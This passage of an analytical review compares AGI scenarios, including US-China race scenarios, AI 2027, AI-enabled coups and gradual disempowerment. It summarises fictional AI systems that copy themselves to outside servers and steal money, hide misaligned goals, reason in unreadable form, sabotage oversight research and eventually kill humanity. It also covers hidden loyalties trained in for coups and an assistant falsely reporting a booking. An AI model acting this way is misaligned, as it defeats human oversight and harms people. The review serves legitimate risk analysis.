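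In Mushroom Cloud Computing there is no treaty. China fears permanent inferiority and considers force, perhaps against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, but note that China has extensive trade to lose and has nuclear weapons, which could restrain it. The scenario also assumes that seizing or destroying a few key suppliers would stop a rival's AI programme. The column heading "development halts" fits both futures only loosely, because work continues in one and the other scenario ends at the threat of war.

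Arms race, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a more detailed path to the same danger. The American and Chinese governments each run a secret national project, and China steals American models. In July 2028 China offers a pause in military AI, but the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. The scenario then has two possible endings. In Hot war, Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and the fighting spreads. In Multipolar world, Chinese ships blockade the island instead, and an American ultimatum and a Chinese nuclear threat lead to a bargain and an uneasy truce. CFG originally planned only the war ending and added the truce after outside experts argued that states might act with more restraint.

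The turning point in Diplomacy comes when an AI model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments enough to restrict the release of more capable systems. In Licensed utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model, and a treaty lets a few licensed companies proceed. In Unstable pause, newer models stop reasoning in readable text, outside researchers cannot study them, and both powers resume racing.

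In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which also needs no treaty, countries slow AI development by threatening to damage one another's projects. Each project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere. Those governments must also be able to act before the project gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher consider this scenario plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but less plausible if that number falls sharply.

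In Off Switch and Halt, governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and can later choose to use them. The halt could last decades. MIRI has since proposed an international agreement, listed among its *Technical Governance Papers*, that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI.

### Four meanings of "centralised"

"Centralised" can refer to one developer, one state, one coalition or one owner of computing power. RAND's definition covers a single actor or a small coalition, yet The AGI Coup appears in the one-actor row even though several companies are racing in that scenario. In Authoritarian Advantage, China's lead is in putting AGI to use. CFG's definition requires a single dominant actor, but its Big AI scenario has none. A US National Project centralises development under one state, whether it has one laboratory or several.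 A global halt would put computing power under joint government control while nobody was developing frontier AI, and Barnett and Scher warn that such control could itself become authoritarian.

In Big AI, no single developer dominates, but one state does. By early 2026 three American companies are roughly level and two more are close behind, and by early 2027 Chinese firms trail by more than a year. An American customer can switch suppliers, but a European government that objects to American policy cannot escape it by switching between American suppliers. Control is divided differently in Arms race, where the American government owns the data centres for a secret project and three companies contribute their research. China still has a rival project.

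If an American company is a year ahead of every other developer, the United States must be at least a year ahead of China. But the United States could also have that lead if several American companies shared it, so the gap between countries cannot show whether one company is in control.

### Whether centralisation decides the outcome

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. Their grid does not test this claim, because all four outcomes appear in both rows and, without probabilities, a reader can't use the row to predict the outcome. They class both The New '90s and The AGI Coup as centralised, yet the two scenarios end differently, mainly because safeguards work in one and fail in the other.

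Centralisation and outcomes can also influence each other. Pavel and colleagues say that their axes are not fully independent, since political decisions before and during development affect how centralised it becomes. In the New '90s, the government takes control because AI favours attackers. A third factor can also affect both axes. For example, cheaper training would let more actors build AGI and make it harder for the United States to dominate. In either case, centralised development and a particular outcome could occur together without centralisation having caused the outcome.

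In CFG's scenarios, too, each pair of endings has the same leading developers up to the split. One pair splits on a training result, another on a research breakthrough, and a third on the choice between a landing and a blockade. CFG designed each pair to contrast, so the pairs show only what its writers consider possible.

Barnett and Scher rate each strategy on four dangers. One is "lock-in," in which harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

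| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from Light-Touch to a national project lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people can obtain dangerous models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in. The risk of losing control stays high. Centralisation therefore changes which risks are greatest more than it changes the overall risk. The ratings are the judgement of two authors who argue for a halt, and they rate the risk of losing control as high because they think nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would lower that rating but could still accept the ones for war and misuse.

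### From building AGI to gaining power

The state that builds AGI first might not dominate. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS argues that a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. To do that, AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks at a cost competitive with the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might not work. CNAS proposes five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects.

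Economic growth depends on deployment and hardware as well as the quality of the AI. A RAND model of competition between a leading and a following economy tracks separate gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and sometimes in capital. The gaps can reinforce one another, because better technology encourages wider use, people learn from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. But a country with the best AI and too few chips to run it could gain less than a rival that uses a slightly weaker system in all its factories.

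The leading country has less influence over information if other countries can choose a different AI supplier. In CFG's Take-off, UnboundAI consults European policymakers and then releases powerful models, partly to prevent American dominance. The leader's military advantage could also fail against nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher note that superintelligence might be unable to prevent a retaliatory strike, and that adversaries could use sabotage or war to stop the leader from developing decisive weapons.

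The other two mechanisms can weaken the country that builds AGI. If the system escapes control, its maker may be among the first to suffer. AGI's political effects can also weaken the country from within. In Authoritarian Advantage, unemployment and unrest leave the United States less able to act abroad. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and measures to deny China American technology.

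How long a lead must last is also uncertain. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. A shortage of computing power could keep the follower from catching up. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country can still benefit from getting AGI second.

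A race also requires both sides to pursue the same goal. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community is not focused on it the way Silicon Valley is, and may never be. China could therefore fall behind in building AGI while benefiting from the wide use of less capable systems.

CNAS distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both have it. Governments may not know which phase they are in, because AGI might arrive gradually or out of sight. This uncertainty is most dangerous when one state is on the cusp. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China acts because it believes it is about to fall behind permanently, and it could believe this even if American AGI were still too costly or unreliable to bring any advantage.

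## AI 2027 and the routes to concentrated control

*AI 2027* describes month by month how control over AI could pass first to one company and its government, and then either to the company's AI systems or to a committee of 10 to 20 people. Other researchers have described a deliberate seizure of power with AI's help and a slow loss of human influence that nobody plans.

### How the authors wrote the story

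Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before publication, as he recalls in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team rewrote it many times. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The AI 2027 team estimated computing power early and used those figures in the story. It forecast dates and takeoff speed later, when moving events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so those forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning rather than generate the story. An error in the takeoff model weakens the case for the story's pace, but correcting it before publication might not have changed the plot.

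Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a story too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup>, or about 67 per cent. AI 2027 tries to allow for this, but Lifland thinks it should have included more surprises. The scenario also had to include specific details that its writers considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals the AI acquires in the story.

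### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because each improvement then helps to produce the next. By early 2026 its coding agents make its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. OpenBrain tries to limit knowledge of the model to about 200 of its staff and 50 officials, but Chinese spies also know about it.

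In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It pools its best researchers under one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

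The theft also makes it harder for OpenBrain to be cautious later in the story. By October 2027, when its safety researchers want to stop using a suspect model, DeepCent is two months behind, so a three-month pause would give up the lead. A company a year ahead could pause that long and still be in front.

The suspect model is Agent-4. Its predecessor, Agent-3, automated coding in March, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks but can check honesty only on a narrow range of questions, so the model ends up with different goals from the ones its developers wrote down. It also reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that could expose it and plans to make its successor serve its own goals. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence, and a whistleblower leaks their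 memo to the press. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are unsure about two of these steps. If the systems that automate research still reason in readable English, people could spot bad intentions much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful. But they also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case the committee would have no warning to consider.

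AI 2027 also assumes a single dominant company. The AI Futures Project's variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), instead puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be contending for the lead at the start of 2026.

### The research speed-up multiplier

The pace of the scenario depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines as the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that equal one week with AI. With a multiplier of 5, progress that would take 100 weeks without AI takes 20.

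The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up at this stage of the story. A multiplier of 4 therefore makes AI improve about (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 times as fast overall.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of computing power, and then by how much AI would shorten that time. The table gives their median estimates, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027.

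| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coder in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4, with a 15 per cent chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best AI researcher, faster and cheaply | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceed the best AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
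| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best person at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

How long the 19-year step takes depends heavily on the multiplier. It would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and about four weeks at 250 times. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the forecast puts the two milestones four months apart. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the step would take nearly four years, and all three steps together (118 years of human work) would take about 24 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very uncertain about these inputs. Their 80 per cent range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

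Several bottlenecks could limit the multiplier. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with eight spent writing code and two spent running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI writes code 100 times faster, the project takes 2.08 weeks, which is about 4.8 times faster. If coding took only five of the ten weeks, the project would be about twice as fast, and even instant coding could not improve on that. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument when they estimate that coding 100 times faster would make research only about five times faster.

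To get beyond 5, AI also has to choose better experiments, a skill researchers call taste. Taste is harder to train than coding because feedback is slower and success is harder to check. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats coding and taste as a single skill, but acknowledges that takeoff could be faster than its model implies if superhuman taste made research vastly more efficient.

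*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes the best-known objection. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. The forecasters replied that their milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities, so a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no weak skill to hold it back. This is a good answer to the claim that they forgot some task, but it makes the milestone harder to reach, so the doubt is now about when AI will reach it rather than about the size of the multiplier.

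In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because they must wait for chips to run experiments. The possible improvements could also run out. If ordinary research would exhaust them in five to ten years, research 100 times faster would do so in 18 to 37 days and then bring little more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than *AI 2027* did, largely because its estimates of the early speed-ups are lower.

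### The two endings

In AI 2027's race ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always grant it. The United States and China, afraid of each other, rapidly build robot factories and weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the goals of the two misaligned systems it replaces. The new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, once robots can run the economy without people.

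In AI 2027, people lose control long before they die. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of directing their future. Politicians and executives still hold every formal office at that point, and the economy is booming.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model that reasons in English, so that people can see how it is misaligned and correct the training of its successors. To stay ahead of China, the President uses emergency powers to move most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent.

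Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys the Oversight Committee, which by then consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Congress has no control over the AI. Committee members can read one another's exchanges with it, which makes it harder for any of them to plot alone. The 2028 election is mostly fair, but only because enough members vote to give both parties equal help from the AI.

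Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee hands this power to Congress and eventually the public, or uses the AI to end democracy and probably keep power indefinitely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander expects such a group to be too divided for outright dictatorship but says "technofeudalism" would still be a fair description. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about *AI 2040*, summarise the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but "irreversible" fits only the outcome in which the committee ends democracy.

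The AI 2027 team thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that they tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. Humanity therefore survives the slowdown ending partly by luck, because researchers happen to solve alignment in the time they have.

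### How a small group could take power

Some committee members in the slowdown ending fantasise about taking over the world, but hold back because their allies or the AI might betray them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what would happen if someone tried. An ordinary coup can fail if soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, but AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. According to *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the paper, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

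The first step is to develop AI that surpasses top experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The plotters then need this AI to work for them and not for their opponents. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

- An institution replaces its staff with AI that is openly loyal to its leader.
- Somebody trains hidden loyalties into AI that others trust and deploy.
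- A few people keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves, because their project is far ahead or because they restrict access within it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if a company's AI is openly required to obey its chief executive, the executive could order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal, perhaps without breaking any law.

The last step turns control of AI into control of a country. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The first two require AI to control a large share of military hardware. An elected leader could start without AI-controlled military hardware by replacing civil servants.

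People who can make AI loyal to a person can probably make it loyal to the law too. Developers could test military systems to confirm that they refuse to help with a coup, and train them to stay out of a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several parties and buying critical government systems from independent suppliers. These measures would make a coup much harder, but they must be in place early, and they are meant to restrain the same executives and officials who would have to adopt them.

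A coup also requires AI that is aligned, at least with the plotters. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power it seized. Some attempted coups might therefore turn out like the race ending of *AI 2027*.

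### How people could lose influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that current trends and incentives could be enough to make humanity lose control, without a coup, a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. The process begins when firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxing AI companies instead of workers. Politicians and managers also delegate more decisions to AI, since those who insist on human judgement fall behind. People then have less influence because institutions need their labour, taxes and consent less than before.

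*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a similar scenario into a flowchart, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford basic necessities. The argument does not depend on poverty, because people without jobs cannot strike even if a generous income keeps them out of hardship. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most people live comfortably on a basic income while AI companies are on course to supply almost all government revenue.

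This can happen only if AI becomes more cost-effective than people in most kinds of work, including management and government. Firms and countries that keep people in charge would also have to be at a competitive disadvantage, and people would have to fail to protect their position while they still have votes, property and jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges these gradual accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is serious because the process would take years and its victims would notice at least part of it. Voters could tax or restrict AI, and customers who had lost their wages would buy less from the firms investing in it. Either could slow AI before people lost their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention is possible but would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation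 and new fundamental research. The disagreement is largely about timing, since a society that waits for clear harm may have little leverage by the time it acts.

### Where the accounts diverge

All three accounts begin with AI doing work that companies and governments used to need people to do. They diverge once institutions rely on AI for important decisions, because they differ on whose goals it serves. In the race ending, AI pursues its own goals, while in a coup it serves a few people. In gradual disempowerment, it may serve millions of owners and officials who all use it lawfully but together produce an outcome none of them chose.

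Outsiders would see little of this step in *AI 2027*. The public learns about Agent-4 only from the leak. Britain's AI Security Institute at first knows nothing of Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, because OpenBrain promised to share models only before releasing them and keeps Agent-3 in-house. In August 2027 the White House gives Britain and its other Five Eyes allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3. The AI Futures Project expects such secrecy to matter more as research accelerates. If AI makes research 50 times faster, keeping a model secret for two months conceals about eight years of progress at the human pace.

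After the vote, the two endings look much the same from outside. In both, the economy grows rapidly, displaced workers are content, the AI gives excellent advice, and the United States and China make peace by adopting a jointly designed system. An observer couldn't tell from any of this whether the AI was aligned. Better indicators would be whether people can read the leading system's reasoning and whether independent researchers can test it before its developer relies on it internally.

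Outsiders could see some of the preparations for a coup, such as a rule that military AI must obey one person or a government's dependence on a single supplier. They would need access to the model and its training records to detect a hidden loyalty. Gradual disempowerment would be the most visible of the three, because wages, tax receipts and the use of AI in government appear in public statistics. But no single figure would show when people had lost control, and rising incomes could make the trend look harmless.

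Governments may be poorly prepared even if they notice. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that rated whether governments could respond to various AI crises without special preparation. Existing institutions seemed less able to cope with loss of control or concentrated power than with biological or cyber attacks. The team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so the result is tentative. In one scenario of concentrated power, they found no indispensable emergency capability. They suggest this could mean that their list was incomplete or that the problem was not one for emergency response.

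## Scenarios in which change is gradual

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades and people to stay in control throughout. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, about a year separates automated coding from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

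Narayanan and Kapoor predict what they consider the median outcome and also recommend how to treat AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they recall that when the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045. Their account is harder to check than *AI 2027* because it has no dated story and commits them to fewer specific events.

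### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI model to its social effects into four stages and expect delays at each. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides for a World Bank conference, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is limited |
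| Applications | Developers turn models into products | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably where errors are costly |
| Adoption | Individuals start using the products | People create simple apps with AI | Habits change slowly, and people must learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Change often needs collective action |

Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time. Neither a breakthrough model nor a disappointing one is therefore evidence for or against their argument.

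Self-driving cars show how slowly AI applications can develop. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Developers may also have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each firm, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

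Poor reliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any of them. A firm can safely hand over work only in the first case. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that accuracy rose dramatically across models released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

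Adoption figures can mislead because they often count users without measuring how much each person uses the product. About 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers within three years, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot account. To take invented figures, if 40 per cent of workers each used AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI would be in use for 1 per cent of all working time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used those models on any given day.

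Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because no single user or firm can bring it about. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are widely recognized. Competition can also offset the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce more documents, lawyers become more productive, but the case may not end any sooner.

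### Why people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Many safety researchers try to ensure that a very powerful system would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming powerful, using methods that engineers already apply to other machines, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold, and giving each program only the access it needs.

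They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that the systems do it. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because either reviewers would approve everything without checking it or their companies would lose business to less careful competitors.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI, except where speed is decisive, as in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They do not think an experiment in which people give up a small sum to charity tests the second prediction, because of the words "against their own interests".

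"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that markets will encourage companies to control their AI, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But the harms of social media are hard to trace to a product, so neither customers nor regulators have put much pressure on companies to prevent them. The argument is therefore more convincing for AI that drives a lorry than for AI that gives political advice.

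Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker against AI systems with hidden goals. They argue that organisations will test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally would fail early. A system like *AI 2027*'s Agent-4 would hide its goals to pass those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. But Agent-4 works inside the company that built it, where outside customers and regulators cannot slow its adoption.

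Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two other limits. It excludes military AI, which is central to many of the scenarios about national rivalry. Competitive pressure is also their reason for rejecting human approval of every decision, and in the gradual disempowerment argument that same pressure leads to a loss of human influence.

### The electrification analogy

The main historical evidence for gradual change is the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. A steam engine typically drove a whole factory through long rotating shafts, and machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners gave machines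 separate motors and rearranged the building around the flow of work. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* (2017), workers then had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them.

Mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable, and new limits on immigration made American labour more expensive. Both changes helped to end the delay, and productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. An economist looking at productivity figures in 1915 would have had little warning of this surge. AI's effects could also be slow to appear and then arrive quickly.

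Research on individual factories suggests another explanation for the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds large productivity gains from electricity, yet many manufacturers did not adopt it. The paper points to finance and infrastructure as the obstacles. If the need to redesign work caused most of the delay, AI could spread just as slowly, but if the main causes were missing power lines and loans, it could spread faster, because a firm can rent AI through an internet connection it already has.

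### Whether AI could remove the obstacles

AI might be able to redesign an office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not eventually do anything a person can, including manage other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, developers can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. The LessWrong forum post *AI is not normal technology* adds that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

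Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would therefore make engineers only 1.5 times as fast. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan says that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. The limit of 1.5 assumes that people still do the other two-thirds of the work, so it would rise if AI could also question customers, plan the product and maintain it.

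Medicine is hard to speed up with AI because developing a treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. AI could choose better drugs and design better trials, but researchers would still have to wait five years to measure five-year survival. Regulators would also have to agree to replace any part of a trial with a simulation.

AI could also get around slow organisations without changing them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against "AI organizations", large groups of agents that a developer runs alongside existing institutions. Such a firm would not have to retrain staff or rearrange departments, though it would still need customers, suppliers and any legally required licences. This argument is therefore strong where the obstacle is a shortage of skill or poor organisation, and weaker where work has to wait for an experiment, a building or legal permission.

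### What both camps accept

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with three members of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a workshop where Kapoor, Carlini and an *AI 2027* author spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

The statement depends on a demanding definition of "strong AGI". The term means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, although the *AI 2027* camp mentions a possible transition shortly beforehand. When AI takes over one task, people will probably move to another, and some other part of the work will limit progress.

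Both camps considered it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail at ordinary errands in 2029. For example, an assistant asked to book a flight to Paris might get lost on the airline's website and then claim to have booked it. They draw different conclusions from benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while *AI 2027* treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence that automated AI research is near.

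The group shared an expectation that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. This has already proved wrong, at least for mathematics, where AI systems solved major open problems during 2026.

Both camps also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They agreed that governments should build technical expertise, require developers to be open about safety, and watch for companies secretly making rapid improvements in AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can manage the effects of deployment without alignment, while *AI 2027* predicts that such safeguards would fail against increasingly superhuman systems.

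Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their gradual account would fail or stop being useful if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within about ten years of the statement. The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development, so all three thought development in that period more likely than not. A slower route to strong AGI might still fit the gradual account.

This condition defines the outcome clearly but gives little advance warning of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so a laboratory could not build it without long experience of the outside world. On that view, a remarkable laboratory result would not meet the condition. They concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, automating the research that improves it.

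An earlier test is whether a fairly general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan saying that this would significantly change his view. To apply the test, the two camps would have to agree on how often an assistant can make errors, such as booking the wrong flight, and still count as working.

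### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit the speed of its effects more than capability does. They reject both the idea that superintelligence would remove all obstacles and the wish to protect existing professions and rules from any disruption. For instance, they think people should respond to the length of clinical trials by asking how to make drug testing faster, not simply by concluding that AI won't matter much.

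Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In one experiment, they gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people had already written a paper on but not yet published, so the agents could not copy the answer and judges who knew the problem well could assess their work. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with that gap, since others can check a proof, but they weaken Narayanan's suggestion in July that language models seemed nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity.

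Their position on self-improvement has also shifted. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that human control could break down if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, and that it would be better to regulate this process than the amount of computing power. He still thinks outside obstacles would keep such a loop from automatically producing superintelligence. But a rule against closed loops would restrict how companies develop AI, whereas the 2025 essay focused on how people use it.

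### Who gains from gradual change

Who benefits can vary even when change is slow. The British scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same low capability score, but far more firms and countries have access to near-frontier models in Open Frontier.

Slow adoption can favour large firms, because reorganising work costs money before it saves any. Some manufacturers in North Carolina did not electrify because they struggled to raise finance, so the gains went to those who could pay. *Gains from factory electrification* also treats electricity as an early case of skill-biased technical change, which benefits skilled workers more than others. Average wages in American industry rose sharply after factories reorganised, though some workers may still have fallen behind.

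AI suppliers could also gain power gradually. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. If a customer builds its operations around one supplier, switching becomes expensive, and a few suppliers could come to dominate without any sudden jump in capability. But the need for local knowledge could also strengthen customers. A hospital that understands its own work and keeps its own data could make several suppliers compete for its business and keep more of the gains.

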